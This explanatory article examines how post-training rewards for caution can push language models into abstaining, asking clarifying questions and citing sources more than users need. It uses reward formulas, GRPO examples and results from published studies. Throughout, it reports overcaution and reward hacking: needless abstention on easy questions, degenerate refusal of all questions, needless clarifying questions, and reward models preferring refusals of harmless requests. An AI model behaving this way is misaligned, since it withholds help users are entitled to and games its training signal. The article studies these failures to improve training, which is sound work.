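# How Rewarding Caution Produces Models That Abstain, Ask and Cite Too Much

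## How cautious behaviours come to be rewarded, and how a model can exploit that

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Most of its behaviour towards users comes later, in post-training, when developers score the model's responses and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers try to encourage several cautious behaviours this way: abstention (declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, as distinct from refusal, which means turning down a harmful request), asking the user for missing information, asking permission before acting, and citing sources. Each of these helps users in some situations. If the scoring also rewards them where they don't help, training can produce a model that is cautious all the time and not much use.

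Three invented exchanges illustrate the result. A user asks which planet is closest to the Sun. The model replies that it cannot say with confidence and recommends an astronomy reference, although it would have answered "Mercury" correctly almost every time. Another user asks the model to fix a spelling mistake in a draft. It finds "recieve", explains the correction, and asks for permission to make it. A third user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level and gets "100 °C" followed by six references. These include a history of the thermometer and a paper on steam turbines, and most of the six do not give the figure. The problem is roughly that anyone skimming these replies for signs of care would find plenty.

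### Why developers pay for caution at all

Under the usual scoring, models guess too much rather than abstain too much. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so abstaining is never the best response, whatever the student believes about the question. This argument depends on the grader giving blanks and errors the same score. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore the one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which an honest "I don't know" may still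 score lower than an answer with factual errors.

The incentive these benchmarks create can affect a model even if nobody trains on them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by such scores. In their example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its errors to 76.7%. Guessing thus added about 6 percentage points of correct answers and 56 of wrong ones, so most of its abstentions were well placed for anyone who wants to avoid errors.

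If the incentive argument is right, heavy training on right-or-wrong rewards should make models worse at abstaining, and there is decent evidence that it does. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as those with missing details, false premises or outdated facts. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary versions they came from. The drop showed up even in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a checkpoint after each training stage, so the stages can be compared. Training on example answers and then on human-style preferences mostly raised abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning against automatic checks of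 correctness, lowered it. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that the right-or-wrong reward caused the drop, but they did not run the experiment that would isolate its effect.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones show the same pattern. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six pairs of open models, most of them newer, with a reasoning version and an ordinary version in each pair. The ordinary versions were more reliable at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were more reliable at answering. Greater general ability doesn't seem to fix this. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which reports on a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain and then explain what is missing, found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable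 queries.

AbstentionBench found that when models abstained, they were usually right to, and that they failed almost entirely by not abstaining when they should have. Over-caution is therefore mostly a risk that arises when developers try to correct guessing by rewarding "I don't know", because they can go too far.

### How a preference becomes a habit

How cautious behaviours overshoot depends on how models are trained. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes the standard method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model produce responses, score these with the reward model, and update the language model towards higher scores. The model being trained is called the policy because the algorithm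 treats it as a rule for choosing responses.

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label that says which is better. For the prompt "What year did my grandmother emigrate?", a labeller might choose "I have no way of knowing that" and reject "1952". The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, explain. To fit it, developers assume that the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one response over the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

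$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}}$$

Fitting means adjusting $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum of $\log(1 + e^{r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)})$ over all the pairs. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the model assigns the labeller's choice a probability of 73%. If the gap is 3, the probability is 95%. The formula depends only on this gap, not on the labeller's reason for choosing. The labeller preferred "I have no way of knowing that" because nobody could know the date from the prompt. But a reward model can widen the gap just as well by learning to give higher scores to responses that contain the phrase "no way of knowing", and it can easily learn this if the cautious response wins most of the pairs.

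In the last step the policy $\pi_\theta$ trains against that score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy's starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well.

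Suppose a policy starts out abstaining on 5% of its attempts at a prompt and ends up abstaining on 95%. Counting only the choice between answering and abstaining, the divergence is about 2.65. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values of $\beta$, the coefficient on the divergence penalty, as 0.001 to 0.05. At 0.05, the penalty for the whole change is about 0.13, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1. Any flaw in the reward that adds more than that for abstaining outweighs the penalty.

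Many developers now run the reinforcement learning step with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses, and the reward scores each one. The algorithm then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how much any one step can change. What matters to a response is therefore how it did against its neighbours.

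Suppose the reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, and four responses to a hard question receive 1, 0, −1 and −1. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.51, the abstention 0.30 and each error −0.90. Training reinforces the abstention, despite its reward of 0, because most of the other responses did worse. On an easy question with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the abstention gets an advantage of −1.73. The scheme should work this way, since the group's results reflect how difficult the question is, but it does so only if the rewards are correct.

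### Learned rewards and hand-written rewards

The rewards in that example came from a fixed rule, not a reward model. Hand-written rules are common when a program can check the outcome, as with a mathematical answer or a unit test for code, and this method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Che and colleagues describe a growing line of work that discourages guessing with rules that give +1, 0 or a negative reward. The size of the penalty determines how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. The training algorithm works the same way whether the reward comes from a rule or a model. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), for instance, describes GRPO training on the scores of a learned Bradley–Terry reward model.

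Learned and hand-written rewards go wrong in different ways, which affects how to interpret the evidence. A learned reward model rewards whatever went along with approval in its training pairs. Wang and colleagues mention an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as typical examples. A hand-written reward avoids this problem but ignores everything its author left out. If it scores only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation. Much of what researchers know about training models to abstain comes from hand-written rewards on problems where the experimenter already knew which questions had no answer. Such results show how a policy responds to correct labels, but they give little evidence of how a reward model fitted to people's preferences will score "I don't know" on an ordinary question.

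### The behaviour and the condition that justifies it

Both kinds of reward are proxies for what the developer wants. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as any behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, which is the reward developers would be happy to optimise if they could write it down. Under this definition, a policy that drifts towards declining easy questions because a phrase earns points is reward hacking, even if the model doesn't intend to exploit the reward.

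Rewards for cautious behaviours are unusually easy for a model to exploit, because each behaviour is right only under some condition, and its wording alone doesn't show whether that condition holds.

| Behaviour | What a scorer can read off the response | What makes it right |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | A phrase such as "I don't know" | The question has no answer, or the model would probably get it wrong |
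| Clarifying question | A request for more information | The instruction is ambiguous in a way that changes the work |
| Approval request | "Shall I go ahead?" before an action | The action is risky or hard to undo |
| Citation | A link or reference | The claim needs support, and the source gives it |

AbstentionBench shows that it is easier to detect whether a response abstains than whether abstaining was appropriate. For the first task, Kirichenko and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, small even at the time, and it agreed with human annotation on 88% of a sample. For the second, they needed labels from elsewhere. For some datasets, they made answerable questions unanswerable by deleting their context. For one set of questions about current events, the label depends on whether the answer has changed since the models' training data ended, which can't be determined from the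 question alone. People also find appropriateness harder to judge. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked participants directly whether each question was answerable, after showing them examples of both kinds. The participants did better than chance on the unanswerable questions, but worse than on the answerable ones, with the difference concentrated in mathematics. Labellers who are comparing two fluent responses, and haven't been told to look for a missing premise, will presumably miss more.

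A reward that tracks only the cautious behaviour gives a justified "I don't know" the same score as an unjustified one. Lambert and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem in reward models' handling of refusals, a related behaviour. Used as a reward model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked the refusal above the helpful response on 93% of dangerous requests. On harmless requests that merely contained alarming words, it ranked the helpful response higher only 41.6% of the time, which is below chance. They trained no policy against it, but such a policy would probably have learned to refuse many harmless requests too.

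A reward can also encourage blanket caution without giving any points for caution. In the 2026 experiments by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered SimpleQA under instructions that stated the penalty for errors. When that penalty was three points per error, all four scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them. Such a program is a simple example of a degenerate policy, one that earns a high reward by repeating a single behaviour whether or not the case calls for it. The models could have scored higher still by abstaining selectively, but unlike blanket abstention, that requires telling which questions they are likely to get wrong.

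Encouragingly, the policy itself often does detect the condition. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models identify the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their written reasoning, then carry on regardless. Li and Gu (2026) describe the same pattern in *AbstentionOPSD*, where the reasoning mentions the gap and then fills it with a convenient assumption. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate copies of themselves that had been instructed to abstain. Ten updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem improved abstention across seven benchmarks. So, at least for missing premises, the difficulty is mainly in getting the scorer to detect the condition. A reward that did so could build on what the policy already detects.

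## Setting the reward for an abstention

Sometimes abstaining is justified simply because the model would probably get the question wrong. The scorer then only needs to grade the answers, without judging whether each abstention was appropriate, provided the developer has set sensible rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. If wrong answers score far enough below abstentions, the model gets the most reward by answering the questions it usually gets right and abstaining on the rest.

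### The break-even probability

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$ and an abstention earns $r$, and the policy would answer some question correctly with probability $p$. On average, answering earns

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda$$

while abstaining earns $r$ regardless of $p$. Answering therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{r+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The useful values of $r$ lie between $-\lambda$ and $1$. At $r = 1$, even a certain answer earns no more than an abstention, and at $r = -\lambda$, even a wild guess earns at least as much as an abstention.

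The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the modern version, given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error costs 1, a rejection costs $c$, and the best classifier rejects whenever its most probable class has a probability of $1-c$ or less. The formula above is Chow's rule with $c = (1-r)/(1+\lambda)$, which is $1/(1+\lambda)$ when $r = 0$. So although the developer sets both $r$ and $\lambda$, the only real decision is the break-even probability. Under GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group, any two settings with the same break-even probability give the same advantages.

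Some researchers write the threshold directly into the reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the break-even probability is exactly $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.85$, the reward is 0.15 for a correct answer and $-0.85$ for a wrong one.

The policy doesn't need a precise estimate of $p$ to follow the rule. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for rejecting is 0.2, so it is enough to know that a class has a probability above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

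When $\lambda = 1$, the formula reduces to $(1+r)/2$. The table applies three values of $r$ to six questions. The model's probability of answering each question correctly is invented.

| Question | $p$ | $r=-0.25$ (break-even 0.375) | $r=0$ (0.5) | $r=0.3$ (0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 0.95 | answer | answer | answer |
| Year the Suez Canal opened | 0.70 | answer | answer | answer |
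| Length of the Danube | 0.60 | answer | answer | abstain |
| Architect of a provincial theatre | 0.45 | answer | abstain | abstain |
| Birthplace of a minor poet | 0.30 | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| Attendance at a 1931 football match | 0.10 | abstain | abstain | abstain |

A policy that answered all six would average 3.1 correct answers and 2.9 wrong ones. Under the three rewards, these averages fall to 2.7 correct and 1.3 wrong, then 2.25 and 0.75, then 1.65 and 0.35. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.3 makes the policy abstain on the Danube question, which loses 0.6 of a correct answer on average and avoids 0.4 of a wrong one. Whether that is over-abstention depends on how bad a wrong answer is, which the formula can't determine. Raising the penalty also increases abstention. With $r=0$ and $\lambda = 10$, the break-even probability is 0.909 and the best policy answers only the question about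 the capital of Australia. At $\lambda = 20$ it is 0.952, and the best policy abstains on all six.

A model that abstains too much may therefore be responding correctly to a reward for abstaining that is too high, or it may have failed to learn when to abstain under a reasonable reward. The two cases need different fixes, and the abstention rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

### Varying the reward on two small models

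In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 1 and varied $r$. They used GRPO to train two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The percentages below are for models trained with reinforcement learning alone, except for the first row, which shows the untrained models with the same option available.

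| $r$ | Break-even | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so a typical figure here could easily be off by 10 points, but the large changes are still clear. Granite almost never abstains at $r=-0.25$, abstains on most questions at $r=0$, and answers none at $r=0.3$. Qwen changes gradually and still answers 58% of the questions at $r=0.3$.

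A likely reason is that the models start with different accuracies. Granite gets about 47% of these questions right when it has to answer them all. If it couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones, its best policy would be to answer everything at a break-even of 0.375 and nothing at 0.5, which is close to what it learned. Qwen gets about 67% right, which is still just above the break-even at $r = 0.3$.

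Granite could partly distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. At $r=0$, it answered about 21% of the questions and got roughly 71% of those right, which is above the break-even of 0.65 that applies at $r=0.3$. Abstaining on every question at $r=0.3$ was therefore over-abstention by the definition used here. Out of 100 questions, answering those 21 would have earned 9 points (15 correct minus 6 wrong), while abstaining on them earned 6.3. The difference is less than 0.03 points per question across all 100, so learning to answer selectively would have increased the reward very little.

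Jha and colleagues conclude that values of $r$ from about −0.25 to 0.3 consistently reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. This overstates the benefit, at least when the baseline is an untrained model that is also allowed to abstain. Compared with that baseline, Qwen's wrong answers fell noticeably only at $r=0.3$, from 27.3% to 10.3%, and its correct answers fell by about as much, from 65.4% to 48.0%. At $r=0$, Qwen gave about as many wrong answers as before training and fewer correct ones.

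On MATH, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, the reward for abstaining had no effect on abstention. Granite trained at $r=-0.25$ got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained. The untrained model had abstained on 0.03% of problems. Training sampled eight responses per problem, so at that rate only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. Terven and colleagues explain why the other groups don't help the model learn to abstain. If every sampled response is an answer, changing the reward scheme shifts the rewards without changing how the responses compare. With one correct answer and three wrong ones, for example, GRPO gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 10.

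One remedy is to teach the model to abstain before reinforcement learning starts, by having it imitate example responses. Jha and colleagues tried two sets of examples. In one, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". In the other, a method called R-Tuning, they replaced the answers to questions that the untrained model had got wrong. With the random version, Granite did abstain on MATH. At $r=-0.5$ it got 35% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, correct answers fell by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by only 8, which is not worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the reward for a correct one.

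R-Tuning should have worked better, since its labels depend on which questions the model can answer correctly. But about 60% of its examples ended up as "I don't know", and Jha and colleagues think the model never recovered from this. On MATH, raising $r$ from −0.95 to 0 increased abstention from 5% to 96%. Yet the model never got more than about half of its answered problems right, which the untrained model had achieved while answering everything. Raising $r$ made the model abstain more often but did little to direct the abstentions to problems it would have got wrong. On MedMCQA, after the same training, $r$ had little effect even on how often the model abstained, with abstention staying between 4% and 8% for every value from −0.5 to 0.1.

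### TruthRL's three-valued reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the best-known version of this reward in *TruthRL*: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and compared the results with those from a two-valued reward that gives −1 to both errors and abstentions. Like the benchmark scoring described earlier, the two-valued reward gives a model no reason to abstain rather than guess.

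Llama-3.1-8B, given retrieved documents, originally answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. The two-valued reward raised correct answers to 60.3% but left 39.5% wrong, with almost no abstentions. The three-valued reward gave 56.6% correct and 19.4% wrong, which is about 4 points fewer correct answers and 20 points fewer errors than the two-valued reward. The abstentions were also reasonably well placed, since the model abstained 84.5% of the time on a subset of questions that almost no method could answer.

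Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 increased abstention from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% and reduced errors from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They recommend 0 because it gives the highest "truthfulness", which they define as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. But that measure also scores an abstention as 0, so it favours a model trained with that reward. If an abstention is worth 0.5 instead, the model trained at 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained at 0 scores 49.2. The comparison shows that the models respond to the reward, but not that 0 is the right reward for other applications.

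They also tried making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. If the model had failed a question in all 256 attempts before training, abstaining earned +1 and any other response earned −1. Adding this rule to the three-valued reward made results slightly worse overall. They attributed this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

The grader matters at least as much as the reward for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model-based grader with a simple rule-based one, the policy abstained on nearly everything, with 3.6% wrong answers and essentially no correct ones. The break-even formula suggests why. If a grader marks a fraction $e$ of correct answers as wrong, the policy earns credit with probability $p(1-e)$, so its chance of being right has to exceed the break-even probability divided by $1-e$. At a break-even of 0.5, a grader that rejects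 half of all correct answers raises this threshold to 1, so even an answer that is certain to be right earns no more on average than abstaining. Crude graders do make this kind of error. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses graded by exact matching, chosen to cover different cases rather than to be representative, and found 40 correct answers marked as wrong and no wrong answers marked as correct.

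### A range of models from bold to cautious

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) keeps $r$ at 0 and trains a separate model at each of several values of $\lambda$. The main experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the solver must work out which characters always lie. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right and nearly all the rest wrong. The model trained at $\lambda=1$ answered about 80% of them and got 95% of those right. At $\lambda=10$, over 99% of the model's answers were correct. By the end of training, this last model abstained mostly on the hard puzzles, but partway through it was also abstaining on 97% of the easy ones.

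At $\lambda=20$ the model abstained on everything, and here the price was not to blame. Scored with a penalty of 20 per error, the model trained at $\lambda=10$ earned 0.559 per puzzle, while silence earns 0. A better policy was clearly within reach of the same model, and training at $\lambda = 20$ missed it. (A later section deals with how training can end in constant refusal under a correct price, a problem that Che and colleagues analyse in detail.)

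Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems and the 1.7-billion-parameter one on MedMCQA.

| $\lambda$ | Break-even | MATH: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | MedMCQA: correct / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 50.1 / 49.9 / 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 31.9 / 21.9 / 46.2 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 15.9 / 5.2 / 78.9 |
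| 5 | 0.833 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 6.3 / 0.9 / 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | almost none answered |

On MATH, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 nearly halves the wrong answers and loses less than 1 point of correct ones. Raising it from 5 to 10 loses 19 points of correct answers to avoid 2.5 points of wrong ones, or between seven and eight correct answers per error avoided. This trade follows from the reward, since a penalty between 5 and 10 makes avoiding one error worth that many correct answers.

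To check whether the abstentions were well placed, Mohamadi and colleagues looked at how the model trained without a penalty did on the problems that each cautious model usually declined. On MATH, it solved 34% of the problems declined at $\lambda=1$, compared with 88.5% of all problems. It solved 75% of those declined at $\lambda=10$, which is still below the break-even of 0.909. This is a good check for over-abstention and needs only a second model and an answer key. But it gives only an average, so some of the declined problems were probably worth answering.

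### Who should choose the penalty

With abstention scored at 0, $\lambda$ is the number of correct answers worth giving up to avoid one wrong answer. The right value depends on what happens after the model replies, which the engineers who run the training usually don't know. Whoever deploys the model should choose it, ideally after talking to the people who will deal with its mistakes. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest something like 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help, and say the penalty should also account for the effort of checking answers.

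Most people will find it easier to say how sure the model should be before it answers than to choose a penalty directly. If the required confidence is $t$ and abstentions earn 0, the penalty for an error is $t/(1-t)$, which is 4 for 80% confidence, 9 for 90% and 19 for 95%. Abstaining may have drawbacks too, for instance when a nurse has to phone a pharmacist because the model declined to answer. A slightly negative abstention reward $r$ accounts for this. If the penalty is 20 for an error and 0.2 for the phone call, the break-even probability is 0.943, compared with 0.952 if the call carried no penalty.

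The developer must then check whether the model can meet that standard. Mohamadi and colleagues recommend using a development set to measure the wrong-answer rate, the abstention rate, the accuracy on answered questions, and the reward as it would be scored in deployment. If no version of the model is right often enough to meet the threshold, the model isn't good enough for this use, and lowering $\lambda$ until it answers again would only hide that.

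### One price for easy and hard questions

The table for MATH and MedMCQA shows why a price that works on one set of questions can fail on another. At $\lambda=10$ the MATH model still answers two thirds of the problems, while the medical model abstains on 99.6%. The medical model's silence is roughly what the price calls for, because none of the medical models got more than 87% of its answers right. At $\lambda=1$, which works very well on MATH, the medical model still gets about 41% of its answers wrong. A penalty strict enough to make its answers reliable leaves it with almost nothing to say. ("Hard" here means hard for a particular model, and the medical model was also the smaller of the two.)

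Other experiments show the same dependence. Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Their best method earned 0.042 points per question on TriviaQA but −0.012 on the harder NQ-Open, where abstaining on everything would have scored better. Exact-match grading caused some of that loss, and correcting the grades of the reviewed answers raised the score to −0.004. Even with retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' models also scored slightly below zero on MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts.

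*TIAR* (2026) treats this as a flaw in the +1, 0, −1 reward, since the threshold stays at 0.5 however difficult the training questions are. A fixed threshold seems right as a measure of the harm errors do. A wrong answer about a rare disease does no less harm because the question was hard, and $p$ already accounts for the difficulty. The problem is that the policy may not learn when to abstain. If nearly every question is easy, abstaining almost never earns more than answering, and the policy gets little practice at it. If nearly every question is hard, abstaining on all of them earns almost as much as choosing carefully which to answer, as it did for Granite. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards often push models into abstaining on every question early in training. Some methods therefore adjust the reward for abstaining during training, which a later section covers. A simpler precaution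 is to measure the model's accuracy on each set of questions before training and compare it with the break-even probability.

### Choosing the threshold after training

If different deployments need different penalties, one model could serve them all by responding to a penalty stated in the prompt, but this has worked poorly so far. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single MATH model on prompts with penalties from 0 to 10, and its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

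Even retraining may not give much control. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the TruthRL recipe on three models and three factual benchmarks, with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The break-even probability rose from 0.25 to 0.75, yet coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, coverage was nearly complete at $r=-1$ and dropped abruptly at −0.9, where the break-even probability is only 0.05. Raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference. These findings are hard to reconcile with the orderly results of Mohamadi and colleagues, whose medical model's coverage fell from 54% to 21% when $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 2. The experiments differ in training algorithm, prompts and data, and neither isolates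 the cause.

Zhang and colleagues propose leaving abstention out of the reward. They train the model only to answer correctly, then fit a small classifier to its internal activations to predict whether each answer is right, and withhold answers that score below a threshold. Each deployment can set its own threshold and change it later without retraining, which gives it control over coverage (the share of questions answered) that TruthRL lacks. When both methods answered the same number of questions, this method's error rate was slightly lower than TruthRL's, by 1.5 percentage points on average, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. Terven and colleagues also had more success with a separately trained answer checker than with reinforcement learning. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, the checker raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the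 error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

The quality of the confidence estimate matters a great deal. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their MATH models with one trained to state its confidence in words. They withheld this model's answers when its stated confidence was below the break-even probability. At a penalty of 10, the directly trained model and the confidence-based one had similar error rates (2.8% and 2.6%), but the first answered 62.9% of the problems correctly and the second 42.7%.

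## Setting the cost of a clarifying question

When a model is unsure what a request means, it can also ask a clarifying question. Asking can turn a likely failure into a success, but it takes up the user's time and delays the work. A reward therefore needs a penalty for asking, just as it needs one for abstaining.

### When a question is worth asking

The rule is to ask when the expected gain from acting on the reply exceeds the cost of asking. It belongs to the theory of the value of information, which Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, trace to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. If $u(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$, $s$ is the user's reply and $c$ is the cost of the question, the model should ask when

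$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid s]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)] > c$$

The first term is the average payoff if the model hears the reply and then picks the best action. The second is the payoff of the best action without a reply.

Suppose a user writes "send the report to Sam" and has two contacts called Sam. Based on the user's recent emails, the model assigns a 95% probability to one and 5% to the other. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one 0, so sending the report without asking earns 0.95 on average. Asking first raises this to 1 if the user's reply settles the matter. If the scoring deducts 0.1 for asking, the model should just send the report, because asking gains only 0.05.

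Adding a bonus of 0.1 for asking raises its reward to 1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, which beats 0.95, so the best policy asks. Any bonus above 0.05 would have changed this decision. If the likelier of two readings has probability $q$, asking gains $1-q$, so a cost of 0.1 makes it worthwhile only when $q$ is below 0.9. With the bonus, asking is worthwhile whenever $q$ is below 1, so the policy should ask about every request that leaves any doubt. Leaving the cost out of the reward has the same effect. This mistake is easy to make because the cost falls on the user, and scoring only the finished task doesn't measure it.

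The gain from asking also depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. If sending the report to the wrong Sam would leak confidential figures and earn −4, the gain rises to 0.25 and the model should ask. If both readings lead to the same action, the gain is zero however uncertain the model is. The user also has to be able to answer. With readings at 70% and 30%, a reliable reply is worth 0.3, but if the user knows the answer only one time in four, the question is worth 0.075, which no longer exceeds the penalty for asking.

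Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, even a small bonus for asking a question can have a large effect. Suppose four responses to a clear request all succeed, and two of them asked a needless question first. With a bonus of 0.01 and no penalty, the rewards are 1.01, 1.01, 1 and 1, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A bonus of 0.1 gives the same advantages. So on easy tasks, where asking helps least, a tiny bonus pushes the policy towards asking as strongly as a larger one would. If the penalty is slightly larger than the bonus, the policy is pushed equally hard away from asking. The size of the penalty matters only in groups where some responses fail.

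A question's value also depends on when the model asks it. Gulati and colleagues removed details from agents' instructions and then supplied them at fixed points during the task. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, agents that lacked the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. Supplying the goal after 10% of the expected steps raised this to 78%, but supplying it halfway through gave only 44%, and at 70% it made no difference. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more gradually. These two results come from only 18 and 28 combinations of task and model. They also claim in the abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their code repair results, supplying the goal at 90% still gave 71% success, compared with 46% without it. Still, a flat bonus rewards early and late questions about the goal equally,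 even though the early question is usually more useful.

### How often agents ask, and about what

The most recent measurements come from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026), a test of agents that operate a web browser. A language model played 44 users, who described 74 tasks in their own words and often left out requirements. The nine agents could ask each user up to five questions. They asked 609 in all, and only 24% were about something the user had omitted. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement of the task.

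GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of runs on information tasks and 53.5% of runs on action tasks, such as booking a stay or sending an email. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% and 49.3%. No other model asked in more than 5% of runs on information tasks, although users left out the most in those tasks. GPT-6 Astra asked more often than Claude Opus 5.5, but only 15% of its 158 questions sought omitted information, compared with 27% of Claude Opus 5.5's 122.

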